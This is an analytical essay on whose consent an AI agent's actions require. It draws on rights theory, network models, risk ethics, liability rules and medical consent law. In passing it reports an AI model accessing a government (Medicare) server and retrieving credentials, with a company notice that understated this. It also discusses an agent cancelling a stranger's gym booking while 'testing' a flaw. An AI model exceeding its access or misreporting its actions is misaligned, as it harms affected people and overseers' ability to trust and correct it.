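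The distinction between permission and performance does not fully answer the objection. Suppose the later flight is a bad deal, but the second friend agrees to it without noticing, and the agent books it without error. She has no complaint about how the agent carried out the plan, so to get any remedy she must show that her consent was invalid, perhaps because the agent misled her. If the agent had never asked, she could have complained that it changed her booking without permission.

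### Notice and a right to contest

An alternative to prior consent is to tell people promptly what an agent has done and let them appeal to someone who can correct it. This does not shift blame onto the people affected, because receiving a notice is not the same as giving permission. It also requires less of people, who need to respond only to the actions they object to. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval produce fatigue and superficial consent.

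They say that a workable process for challenging an agent's action should give the affected person an identifier for the action, the authority claimed for it and the name of the responsible organisation. A colleague should be able to challenge a message sent in their name without seeing the original prompt, and a customer should be able to correct a record without access to an employee's agent. The organisation has to say who reviews challenges and what remedies are available. It must also keep the evidence long enough for people to discover the action's effects, but not indefinitely, because detailed logs can expose private information.

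A consent rule makes the agent wait until somebody answers, whereas notice with a right to contest lets the action stand until somebody objects. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, according to Information Age. If the email had been a request for consent, the delay would only have kept the agent waiting. But it was notice of something already done, so the delay left a flaw in a government server unattended for another day and a half. At the parliamentary hearings, an opt-out rule for training AI on copyrighted work drew a similar objection, that it would put the onus on artists to object.

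Contesting an action also comes too late when nobody can reverse its effects. The airline can move the friend back if her old seat is still free, but it can't take back a file that another party has copied. Shi and DiFranzo propose stronger checks before actions that are harder to repair. On that principle, asking first is worth the burden mainly when a successful complaint could no longer restore what the person had. For actions that are easy to undo, prompt notice and a real review would give a forum most of what it needs without making anyone share the blame.

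The accountability that followed the Medicare incident came from notice. A parliamentary committee questioned Kwon in public, its chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and OpenAI apologised. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether a criminal offence may have occurred. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the official response.

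But OpenAI chose when to send the notice. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and would now inform people even with partial information. The government was considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, so any duty to report needs to include a duty to correct mistakes. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's later statement, as relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

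Services Australia was also answerable to a parliament. The second friend would have to rely on whatever complaints procedure the airline or the agent's developer offers, and only one of the 63 documents in Shi and DiFranzo's audit clearly described such a procedure.

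## Whose consent does an action need?

The friend on the shared airline booking is easy to identify because her name is on it. But an agent's actions often affect many other people, and a consent rule has to specify which of them must agree.

### Why "everyone affected" is too wide

Under the adverse-effects version of the requirement, an action needs the consent of everyone it might make worse off. This can block even an ordinary purchase. Suppose a shopper's agent wants to buy the last ticket to a concert. The next buyer would then miss the concert, so the agent needs her consent. She needs the shopper's consent for the same reason if she wants to buy the ticket. Unless one of them consents, the seat stays empty, which makes the band worse off.

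Honest reviews raise a different problem. Suppose a diner's agent posts that the soup was cold, and the restaurant loses customers. If the agent needed the restaurant's consent to post, the restaurant would allow only praise, and future diners would learn very little from the reviews.

Limiting the consent requirement to actions that cause serious harm would not repair it, because the size of the harm doesn't determine which actions need consent. A bad review can close a restaurant, but the reviewer doesn't need permission to write it. Borrowing a neighbour's bicycle for ten minutes while she sleeps may do no harm at all, yet the borrower should have asked.

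The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice matters a great deal to all of them, but the decision belongs to her, and nobody thinks the five should vote on it.

### Claims, privileges and boundaries

Lawyers have a vocabulary for this distinction. The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, separated several legal relations that people often lump together as "rights". He thought formal definitions of them were always unsatisfactory, so he arranged them in pairs, each matching one person's legal position with the position it implies for somebody else. The extract *Hohfeld on Rights* gives the pairs.

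If one person has a right in the strict sense, now usually called a claim-right, another person has a duty to them. A person has a privilege to do something when the other person has no claim-right against their doing it. Before the sale, both buyers had a privilege to buy the concert ticket because neither had a duty to leave it for the other. Once the shopper owns the ticket, he has a claim-right, and an agent that cancelled his booking to free the seat would breach a duty to him. Hohfeld also lists powers, which are abilities to change these relations, and a person exercises a power by consenting.

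Nozick describes people's rights as boundaries around them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains, people are at liberty to do anything that does not infringe someone else's claim-rights, and those they affect can waive these rights by agreeing. The entitlement version of the consent requirement has the same structure. (Nozick allows some crossings without consent if compensation follows, which complicates the rule.)

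His reason is that people lead separate lives. If an agent gives one gym member's place to another who wants it more, no single person bears the loss and enjoys the gain. One member loses something for the other's benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this argument as suggestive but not compelling support for rights as strong as Nozick's. The entitlement version doesn't need such strong rights, but it still needs an account of what belongs to whom.

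### What the entitlement version inherits

An agent cannot tell whether it is about to cross a boundary until somebody has decided where the boundaries are. If they were drawn unjustly, the agent will ask the wrong person for consent. In England before the reforms of 1870 and 1882, a married woman's savings and furniture generally belonged to her husband. A dealer following the entitlement version would have asked the husband for permission to buy the furniture without consulting his wife.

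On Nozick's theory, whether people's holdings are just depends on how they came to have them. Mack (2022), in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, recalls him saying in the 1970s that he would like an account of the "half-lives" of historical injustices, presumably meaning how quickly claims arising from old wrongs fade. Without such an account, an agent buying a violin can check who owns it now but has no rule for how much a theft a century ago should count.

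Software probably runs into unsettled entitlements more often than unjust ones. A phone number in someone's address book could belong to the person who saved it or to the person who answers it. The company that runs a service often decides such questions in its terms, and it can decide them in its own favour. If the gym stated in its terms that nobody has a right to a place on the waiting list, the entitlement version would no longer protect the removed member, even though that member never agreed to lose the place.

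The adverse-effects version would at least have made the dealer ask the wife. But it also depends on entitlements, though less openly, because "worse off" implies a comparison. When a tenant's agent gives notice, the landlord is worse off than if the tenant had stayed, but perhaps no worse off than if the tenant had never moved in. To choose between these comparisons, the agent has to know what the landlord was entitled to expect, which is mostly set out in the lease.

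### Boundaries that an agent could detect

If entitlements are so disputed, it would help if an agent could identify the boundaries by observation. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI safety researcher Critch (2022) proposes boundaries of roughly this kind. He thinks that whether AI causes human extinction depends largely on whether certain boundaries hold, including those that protect people's bodies and minds. By a boundary he means something like a membrane that separates a living system from its surroundings, not just a social norm. His examples include skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. Asking permission is the procedure for crossing a boundary. In a culture with a norm against touching people without their consent, for example, an employee who wants to hug his boss has to ask first.

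Software can detect a firewall or a password prompt without any theory of property. But barriers often don't match what people are entitled to. A hospital's firewall keeps patients out of their own records, and a fence works just as well around stolen land. At the gym, the booking software had no working barrier at the point where the agent cancelled the place, so a rule of respecting only physical or digital barriers would not have prevented the cancellation.

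Critch addresses missing barriers in a discussion of bargaining. Theories of bargaining usually assume a "disagreement point", which is what each side is left with if talks fail. Critch points out that this is fixed only if something protects it during the talks. If Bird's agent offers the first member a swap but can cancel the member's place anyway, the member has no secure alternative to the swap. To find out what is protected, Critch asks whether a physical boundary exists and, if not, whether a social convention protects one. If there is no convention either, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew which side they would be on.

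Gym members who didn't know where they would be on the next waiting list would almost certainly agree not to cancel each other's places. That gives the right result, but it requires the agent to imagine which rules people would choose instead of detecting a boundary that already exists. It would also be much harder to say what restaurant owners and diners would agree to about reviews.

### When two people agree and others lose

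Requiring consent from everyone affected is too demanding, but requiring it only from the people who make an arrangement may not be enough. *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) studies what happens when people choose their own links, such as friendships or collaborations. Both people have to consent to a new link, but either can cut it alone. A network is pairwise stable if nobody would gain by cutting a link and no unlinked pair would agree to form one. Jackson and Wolinsky assume that a person who neither gains nor loses from a new link will accept it if the other person gains.

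In one of their examples, the people are researchers who write papers together. Each has one unit of time and divides it equally among their projects. If person *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* projects, their payoff is the sum, over every co-author *j*, of

$$\frac{1}{n_i}+\frac{1}{n_j}+\frac{1}{n_i n_j}$$

The first two terms are the time each author puts into the joint project. The last is a bonus for working together, which shrinks as either author gets busier.

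Suppose Ann writes only with Ben, and Cara only with Dan. Each of them gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, for a total of 12. Ben and Cara then agree to write a paper together. Ben now gets 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 from his work with Ann and 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 from his work with Cara, or 3.25 altogether. Ann still gives Ben all her time but gets only half of his, so her payoff falls to 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Cara's payoff also rises to 3.25, and Dan's also falls to 2. The total falls to 10.5, even though everyone whose consent the new link required has given it.

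*How Farsightedness Affects Network Formation* (Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues, 2014) works through the same example and adds the next step, in which Ann and Dan also start writing together. Under the formula, the remaining pairs would then want to do the same.

| Latest agreement | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: two separate pairs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Ben and Cara | 2 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2 | 10.5 |
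| Ann and Dan | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Ann and Cara | 2.78 | 2 | 2.78 | 2 | 9.56 |
| Ben and Dan | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 9.33 |

Every agreement raises the payoffs of the two people who make it, but all four end up with less than they had at the start. The claim that the first new link made things worse overall depends on adding Ben's gain to Ann's loss, which a critic might refuse to do. The bottom row is worse than the original pairs without any such addition, because everyone has lost. The final network is also pairwise stable, because nobody is left to link with and anyone who cut a link would fall from 2.33 to 2.

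Jackson and Wolinsky prove that in this model, for any even number of researchers, the total is highest when they work in separate pairs. Stable networks tend to have too many links, because researchers only partly take account of how a new project harms their existing co-authors. Dividing the proceeds differently does not always solve this. With three or more people, no rule that treats everybody alike and keeps each connected group's proceeds within that group can guarantee that a network with the highest total will be stable.

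Foresight helps a little. Ben and Cara would stay in their original pairs if they expected Ann and Dan to respond by teaming up. Morbitzer and colleagues simulated networks of three to eight people who could look two or three steps ahead, and found that looking ahead avoided the problem only when the network was small enough. Ben and Cara would also be staying because of the response they expect, not out of concern for their old partners, so they would have less reason to stay if Ann and Dan had no way to find new co-authors.

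Links don't always hurt outsiders. In another of Jackson and Wolinsky's models, people benefit from their friends' friends as well as their own, and bear the burden of maintaining only their own links. A new friendship between two people then takes nothing from anyone else, and it may bring others closer to people they value. The consent of the two people involved is a better safeguard here than in the co-author model, where a new collaboration uses up time that others were relying on.

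### Introductions, trades and shared data

AI agents could make the co-author model more realistic. The model assumes that the only downside of a new link is the attention it takes from existing ones. Forming a link normally takes effort too, but an agent that finds a suitable stranger, writes to them and arranges the meeting removes most of it. An agent that introduces Ben to Cara after asking both satisfies the entitlement version, since Ann has no claim to all of Ben's time unless he promised it to her. The adverse-effects version would also require Ann's consent, which would give her a veto over whom Ben works with.

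Neither result is attractive, and a limit on new projects would probably protect Ann better than a veto. All four researchers could reasonably accept a limit of one project each, because it would keep everyone at 3. Such rules can fit into a theory of consent if, as Singh argues, an agent must consent to its role in a shared system and its membership then subjects it to the system's norms.

The agreement to join has to be real, though. Singh recounts the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's criticism of John Locke, who held that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. If living under a government is enough, people who never agreed to it are in the same position as people who did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Nozick's remark that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on". A platform that treats continued use as agreement to its rules has the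 same problem.

Trades can also harm people outside them. If the agents of two shops agree to raise their prices together, both owners may be happy with the deal, but their customers pay more. Competition law in most countries forbids such agreements, which in effect protects customers even when the owners consent. If one shop cuts its prices, its rival may lose more money than any customer would have lost from the price-fixing, yet the law generally encourages price cuts. An agent that follows the entitlement version can rely on such distinctions where the law draws them, but it has no guidance elsewhere.

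Data about one person is often also about someone else. Suppose a woman's agent sends her DNA results to a family-history service, with her consent and the service's. Her brother shares about half of her DNA, so the results may also reveal something about his risk of an inherited disease. He plainly has an interest in what happens to them, but it is much less clear whether he has an entitlement, because the sample came entirely from his sister.

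### Queues, reputations, shared records and photographs

Even where a queue's rules or customs make a place an entitlement, they may give the holder less than she thinks. In Hohfeld's terms, the first member on the gym's list might have a claim against anyone who removes her but no power to pass her place to Bird. An arrangement between two people in a queue can also affect the people between them. Suppose a woman who is third in line at a counter swaps places with a friend who is tenth. Nobody between them has more people ahead than before. But if she keeps her own place and lets the friend in behind her, the six people between them each move back one place. Both friends have agreed in each case. The adverse-effects version requires the consent of those six people before the friend pushes in. The entitlement version does too, if they are entitled to keep their places ahead of newcomers,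 as most people in a queue would insist.

Under the entitlement version, whether an agent needs consent to say something that damages a person's reputation usually depends on whether it is true. Most legal systems give people some protection against damaging falsehoods, but not against every truth they dislike. An agent may therefore post an honest review of the cold soup without asking, but not a made-up one. Truths about private people are harder to judge. In a few minutes, an agent could gather a neighbour's old debts, divorce and drunken photographs, all already public, on one page. Whether it needs the neighbour's consent may depend on where the neighbour lives, since European law gives people a limited right to have search engines drop links to some outdated information about them. The adverse-effects version would protect the neighbour everywhere, but it would also require a dishonest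 builder's consent before an agent could warn his next customer.

People who share a record can usually all change it. Software can check who has access, but access often permits more than the others expect. In a couple's shared calendar, for example, the husband's agent may be able to delete his wife's dentist appointment. If his right to edit the calendar entitles him to do that, the entitlement version lets the agent delete it without asking her. The adverse-effects version would make the agent ask first, but it would also make the agent ask before adding a dinner on an evening when she had hoped to stay in. Most couples would probably want something in between, where each could add entries but not remove the other's. That is also an entitlement, but the calendar's access settings do not record it.

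The photograph of Alice and her friends is the best case for extending entitlements. The photographer usually owns the copyright, and in many places the people in a picture have little power to stop an ordinary, unflattering one from going online. Under the entitlement version, Alice's agent might therefore need to ask only the photographer and could ignore the friends. But the friends are few and easy to reach, and the picture shows their faces, so they have a much better case for a say than the stranger who wanted the last concert ticket. People walking past in the background have a weaker case than the friends, because most viewers won't recognise them and the agent would struggle to find them.

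Even among the friends, one person's veto affects the others. If Mia wants the picture online and Tom does not, his refusal also keeps a picture of her offline. Alice's agent could offer to crop Tom out, which would remove most of his reason to object and still give Mia most of what she wanted.

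## What if some people cannot be asked, or refuse?

Alice's agent can ask Tom about the photograph because Alice knows him. But it can't ask everyone its actions might hurt. If it orders her a pizza, the courier may knock somebody over on the way, and nobody knows in advance who that would be.

Almost anything people do puts somebody else at some small risk, so a rule that required everyone at risk to agree first would forbid ordinary life. Philosophers who write about risk call this the problem of paralysis. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, says such a rule would create "a society of stalemates", in which any resident of a town could stop everyone else from driving there, and the drivers could stop that resident from heating a house with coal.

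Counting effects on people in the distant future makes the problem worse. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The paralysis argument*, point out that everyday acts have large long-run effects that nobody can foresee. They argue that ordinary moral rules against doing harm would therefore imply, absurdly, that people should try to do as little as possible. Many of the people those effects would harm have not been born, so no agent could ask for their consent.

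### Small risks to strangers

The entitlement version of the requirement protects only people's rights, but it could still lead to paralysis, because people have a right not to be killed. Hansson quotes Nozick's question about how small the probability of violating a right can be and still count as a violation. If any probability is enough, this version also forbids the pizza.

A natural fix is to require consent only for risks above some threshold. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, tests this idea on a man who makes toast. The chance that his toaster will start a fire that kills his neighbour is perhaps one in billions, so a threshold of one in 500,000 would permit him to use it. But suppose that one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers holds a single bullet and the rest are empty. The man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at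 his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The neighbour's risk is one in 600,000, which is also below the threshold, yet nobody thinks the man may do this for fun.

A threshold also gives people a reason to spread a risk across many others. In a case that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, somebody can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, where a million people would each have a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between these two risks, he needs nobody's consent to use the river, although the chance of harming at least one person there is nearly two in three. A software agent could easily spread risk in the same way, since it may send a slightly risky instruction to a million accounts without putting any one person above the threshold.

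McCarthy drops the threshold. He accepts that the man with the toaster infringes his neighbour's rights, but thinks this is permissible because the man's reasons outweigh the tiny burden. Smith finds it jarring that someone's wish for toast could outweigh another person's rights. He would consider how abnormal the harm would be, not just how probable. A fatal toaster fire would need some unusual fault to explain it, but a revolver working normally fires when the loaded chamber comes up. The distinction is useful for agents. When Bird's agent "tested" a flaw on a stranger's booking, the loss of the stranger's place was the normal result if the request worked. If an agent's polite email somehow crashed the stranger's laptop, the harm would be more like the toaster fire.

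Another way to avoid paralysis is to ignore individual permission and compare total benefits with total risks. Hansson argues against this with the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't, so the totals favour sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still decline to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

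Hansson starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions. He argues that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Someone who lives near a factory may never buy what it makes, but she may buy things from another factory whose neighbours bear the risk for her. The system would not be equitable if a lower class did all the dangerous work and ended up only slightly better off than it would be on its own.

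This rule requires a justification that holds for each person at risk, but it isn't a form of consent, because nobody asks for permission under it. AI agents could fail to meet this requirement. A gym member without an agent bears the risk that other members' agents will make mistakes, and gains little from those agents' access to the booking system. To satisfy Hansson's rule, the gym would have to offer that member something in return, perhaps by reserving some places for people who book by hand.

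### One refusal among hundreds

Even if an agent can find everybody, it may not get them all to agree. If each of *n* people agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that they all agree is *p<sup>n</sup>*. This chance falls quickly as *n* grows, even when each person is 99% likely to agree.

| People asked | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

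For an even chance of unanimity among 500 people, each of them would have to be about 99.86% likely to agree.

These figures understate the chance of unanimity if people's answers are correlated, as they tend to be when people have the same reasons. If all 500 were certain to give the same answer, the chance of unanimity would be 99% again. But 99% is a generous estimate of the chance that someone will agree to a request from a stranger's software. Under an affirmative standard, someone who never opens the message has not agreed. If each person independently has a 5% chance of missing it and otherwise says yes, an agent that asks 20 people will get agreement from all of them only 36% of the time.

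Some people who don't mind the action will refuse anyway, because they hope to be paid more. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the best-known example, an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres, where 1,000 people own one identical parcel each. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, for a total of $8 million. The 100,000 citizens of a neighbouring town would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million, to have a park there. Everyone could gain from a sale. But the town needs every parcel, so each owner has a reason to hold out for more than $10,000 to get a bigger share of the $2 million surplus. If enough of them do, the total price rises above $10 million and the town doesn't buy the land.

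An agent can write to 1,000 owners in a minute, which makes asking much easier, but the owners still have just as much reason to hold out. Having alternatives helps more. If an agent needs any 20 seats on a train for a school trip, it can skip a passenger who demands too much money to move, but if it needs one particular row, everybody in that row has a veto.

### Acting without agreement and paying for it

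Calabresi and Melamed distinguish two ways in which the law can protect an entitlement against other people. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take or destroy it without agreement as long as they pay a value that a court or another public body sets. One house can have both kinds of protection, since a private buyer needs the owner's agreement but the government may be able to take the house for a road and pay for it. (The law also makes some entitlements inalienable, so that even a willing holder can't sell them.)

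The consent requirement is a property rule. A liability rule would let an AI agent act without asking if its principal paid for the damage. No society could manage with property rules alone, because drivers would then have to negotiate in advance with every pedestrian they might injure.

An example shows what each rule gets wrong. Suppose an agent estimates that an action that benefits its user by 100 will harm each of 20 other people by 2. The estimated harm totals 40, so the action should produce a net gain of 60.

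| Situation | All 20 people must agree | The agent may act if the user pays each person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The true cost is 2 each, and everyone accepts a price the user can afford | Net gain of 60 | Net gain of 60 |
| The true cost is 2 each, but one person refuses | No action, so everyone forgoes the gain of 60 | Net gain of 60 |
| The true cost is 6 each | No action, because the 20 people want at least 120 and the user will pay at most 100 | Net loss of 20 |

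In the bottom row, the liability rule leaves the user 60 better off after paying. The other 20 people each lose 6 and get 2 back, so together they are 80 worse off.

The liability rule does no net harm here as long as the true loss averages less than 5. But an agent could easily be wrong by more than that, because much of what determines the loss is known only to the person who bears it. Perhaps the first member on the gym's waiting list can only come on Tuesdays, when a sister looks after the baby. The booking system doesn't record this, so the agent sees another class on Thursday with plenty of room and concludes that the member will hardly notice.

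Calabresi and Melamed describe a landowner called Taney who says his land is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may love the place. Governments that take land can't tell which, so they generally pay its "objective" value, knowing that this may be too much for some owners and too little for others. Asking Taney after the land is taken doesn't help much, because he can name any figure without risk. Before a sale he has to be more careful, because if he asks too much he may lose a deal he would have liked.

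With a right to refuse, Taney can say no without convincing anyone that he loves his land. Consent lets people act on what they know about their own lives without having to prove it, which is probably the best argument for requiring it rather than compensation. But people can also bluff, because they don't have to prove what they would lose. If the agent in the example has 19 agreements at a price of 2 each, the last person can demand up to 62 before the user would rather give up, and the agent can't tell whether that person stands to lose 60 or 2.

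People also differ in their attitudes to risk. Researchers on a Stockholm University project argue that these attitudes show how much people value what a right protects, and that the strength of their rights against risk should vary accordingly. If so, an agent can't fully assess a risk to a stranger without learning something about that person, and the easiest way to learn it is to ask.

Nozick would object even if the compensation were perfectly accurate. If the 20 people really lose 2 each, any price between 2 and 5 would leave nobody worse off, but a rule of paying exactly 2 gives the user the whole gain of 60. Nozick considers this unfair and arbitrary, and thinks letting people negotiate is the best way to find out what price they would have agreed on.

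Nozick adds that people dread some things even if they know they will be fully compensated. Someone who hears that a stranger may break his arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if so, will spend the month afraid. He would be much less anxious about a stranger borrowing his car on similar terms. Nozick says people may also fear humiliation or embarrassment in this way. That would make a liability rule more acceptable for an agent that takes a parking space than for one that publishes somebody's medical history.

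According to Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, property rules suit cases where it is hard to set a value in advance but easy to bargain, and liability rules suit cases where the value is clearer but bargaining is difficult. *Optional Law in Property* recounts how legal scholars still argue over whether some liability rules work better even when bargaining is easy. Many effects of AI agents fit neither kind of case, because they affect large numbers of strangers whose losses are also hard to value.

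For such cases, a designer could require a wide margin for error. If the action were worth 400 to the user instead of 100, it would produce a net gain even if the agent had underestimated everyone's loss by a factor of nine. The margin would prevent most overall losses, but it wouldn't protect the individuals, each of whom would lose 18 and receive 2.

### What people would have said

If an agent can't ask the people affected, it might try to work out what they would say. Philosophers call this imagined agreement hypothetical consent. Hansson doubts that it can settle questions about risk, because reasonable people decide about risk in different ways. One person would accept a 1% chance of losing $1,000 in return for $20, since the expected loss is only $10. A more cautious person would refuse. If a designer concludes that everyone would agree because he assumes everyone thinks like the first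 person, the conclusion rests entirely on that assumption.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Applying this test doesn't require predicting anyone's answer. A principle that let agents cancel strangers' places whenever a user wanted one badly enough would fail, because the strangers would have a good objection to it. A principle that let agents book available places would probably pass, since people who miss out would want the same freedom for themselves. Scanlon also compares objections person by person, so many trivial gains don't add up to outweigh one serious loss.

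That last feature leads to paralysis again when actions carry risks. Suppose delivery drones save a million households some trouble every year and will seriously injure one person. Each household faces only a one-in-a-million risk beforehand, so it has little ground for objection. But once someone is injured, that person has a far stronger objection to the drones than anyone has to collecting their own shopping. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) asks whether a principle has to be justifiable to each person before or after the outcome is known. It defends the "after" view as a serious option but accepts that it seems to prohibit a range of valuable activities. Endörfer thinks that a compromise between banning such activities and simply allowing them will probably involve compensating the people they harm, which is close to a liability rule.

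Scanlon's test is a sensible way to write rules about people whom nobody can reach, but it doesn't give them any power to refuse, because somebody else has to imagine their objections and judge whether they are reasonable. Taney might or might not be reasonable in wanting $12,000 for his field, but under a hypothetical test he never gets to argue the point. Hypothetical consent is therefore consent in name only. An agent that relies on it has made a judgement about what is fair, and should record the decision as a judgement so that nobody later mistakes it for an answer from the people affected.

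### Silence and continued use

Tacit consent relies on people's actions, such as staying in a country or continuing to use a service. Pitkin objected that Locke's account treats people who never agreed like people who did. Singh reports that she therefore based a government's legitimacy on its moral quality, and stressed that people may have a duty to resist a tyranny. By the same reasoning, somebody would have to examine a booking platform's rules for agents instead of relying on members' continued use. That may be good advice, but it replaces the members' permission with an assessment of the platform.

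Silence sometimes counts as consent. When a committee chair proposes moving the next meeting to Thursday "unless anyone objects", most people would say that the members who stay silent have agreed, because they all heard the proposal and knew that any one of them could stop the change just by objecting.

Agents would rarely have such favourable conditions. Suppose an agent emails 40 flat owners that it will have the lift shut down on Saturday unless somebody objects by Thursday. An owner who is in hospital, or whose spam filter caught the email, has no chance to object. Under tacit consent, only people who received the request and could easily have said no keep the power to refuse, and even their silence would not meet the affirmative standard.

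### Asking a group for one answer

International standards on Indigenous peoples' rights use a different substitute, in which a community gives or withholds consent as a whole. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls for "free, prior and informed consent", meaning that the community decides without coercion, before a project is approved, and with the relevant facts. The declaration forbids moving Indigenous peoples off their land without such consent. For projects such as mines and dams, it requires states to consult communities through their own representative institutions "in order to obtain" consent.

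Those words leave room for disagreement about what follows a refusal. Governments often read them as a duty to seek consent, while many Indigenous organisations read them as a duty to obtain it. In a 2007 case about the Saramaka people of Suriname, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state must obtain consent for large projects that would have a major impact on their territory. Where a refusal binds the state, the people hold the power to refuse as a group. Where the state only has to consult them, it can go ahead after they refuse, so little of that power remains.

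Collective consent, such as a majority vote, prevents a single refusal from blocking a plan, so hold-outs lose their leverage. If each of 500 people has a 0.99 probability of favouring a plan, a majority vote is practically certain to approve it. But people with good reasons to refuse also lose their veto. In a group of 20, the 19 people who would lose nothing can approve a plan that imposes a loss of 30 on the last person. A yes-or-no vote on a finished plan also gives that person no chance to suggest a less harmful alternative, so the group needs a say while the plan can still change.

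Most of the people an AI agent affects don't belong to a group that could give such an answer. An Indigenous people has institutions, a territory and a history of making decisions together, but the people on a waiting list usually have little in common except the list. The gym could ask its members to vote on what agents may do with bookings, and the flat owners may already have a residents' association that an agent could ask about the lift. The million people along the river have no such body, and an agent can't create one by choosing somebody to speak for them.

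## What have medicine and research learned from asking first?

Doctors often treat people who are unconscious, and medical researchers sometimes run a trial on a whole village, so they have had to write rules both for people who can answer and for people who can't. They wrote many of those rules after somebody did serious harm without asking.

### From the doctor's judgement to the patient's

American judges wrote the Nuremberg Code in 1947, while trying 20 doctors and three other people for murderous experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. The first of its ten principles makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and another lets participants end an experiment if they feel unable to go on. No country has adopted the whole code as law, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) includes its consent requirement.

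Shuster's *Fifty Years Later* (1997) explains why the judges wanted more than doctors' traditional ethics. Patients who agree to treatment trust their doctor to act in their interest, or at least to do no harm. That trust may be misplaced in research, because a researcher's main aim is to test a hypothesis. People affected by an AI agent's actions have even less reason to trust it, since it works for somebody else.

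Witnesses at the trial disagreed about whether prisoners could consent freely. Defence lawyers pointed out that American researchers had run malaria experiments on prisoners. Werner Leibbrand, a German psychiatrist who testified for the prosecution, condemned those experiments too, because he thought prisoners could not really volunteer. Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist who also testified for the prosecution, thought prisoners in a democracy could refuse without fear of punishment.

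*The Belmont Report* (1979), which a national commission wrote for the US health department, bases consent on respect for persons, which means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to. It treats research on prisoners as a dilemma, because barring them denies them a choice that others have, but admitting them may expose them to pressure.

In ordinary treatment, British courts long let doctors decide which risks to mention, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted the omission. The UK Supreme Court ended that in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger, and was just over five feet tall. She faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention it because she thought a serious injury to the baby was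 very unlikely, and that women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen left Montgomery's son with cerebral palsy.

Doctors must now take reasonable care to tell patients about any "material" risk and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material doesn't depend only on its size. In an Australian case that the court followed, an operation risked blinding a patient in her only working eye.

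The obstetrician did not mention the risk because knowing about it would have changed her patients' answers, which is also why it was material. An agent that needs someone's consent has the same motive to leave out such facts. Under the court's test, it would have to disclose them regardless of what other developers' agents usually disclose.

### What has to happen besides a signature

Suppose a hospital invites a woman with asthma to join a trial of a new inhaler. Before anyone approaches her, an ethics committee (called an institutional review board in the US) has checked the plan and the consent form. A researcher then explains the trial's purpose, its risks and the other treatments available, and checks that she has understood. *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (2011), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires that she have enough opportunity to consider whether to join.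 If she agrees, the researcher records her consent, and she can still leave the trial later.

The signature is a small part of consent. The UK Supreme Court said that doctors don't fulfil their duty by "bombarding" patients with technical information, let alone by routinely getting them to sign a form. The court also considered the objection that consultations are too short for a proper discussion. It replied that a legal duty was needed to make hurried doctors stop and talk, and that doctors in other countries had presumably adjusted to similar rules.

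The Nuremberg Code makes everyone who starts, directs or takes part in an experiment personally responsible for the quality of the consent, and they can't delegate that duty "with impunity". On that principle, a company could let an agent ask people for consent, but would remain responsible for whether they had really agreed.

Leaving a trial doesn't always undo its effects. Ivy conceded at Nuremberg that the prisoners in the malaria experiments could not simply withdraw once they had the disease. Before they start, researchers therefore have to explain what can't be reversed, as Bird's agent would have had to do before cancelling a place it couldn't restore.

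### How much people understand

Even with all these steps, many people misunderstand what they agreed to. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of how well trial participants, or the parents of child participants, understood their trials.

| What people needed to understand | Share who did |
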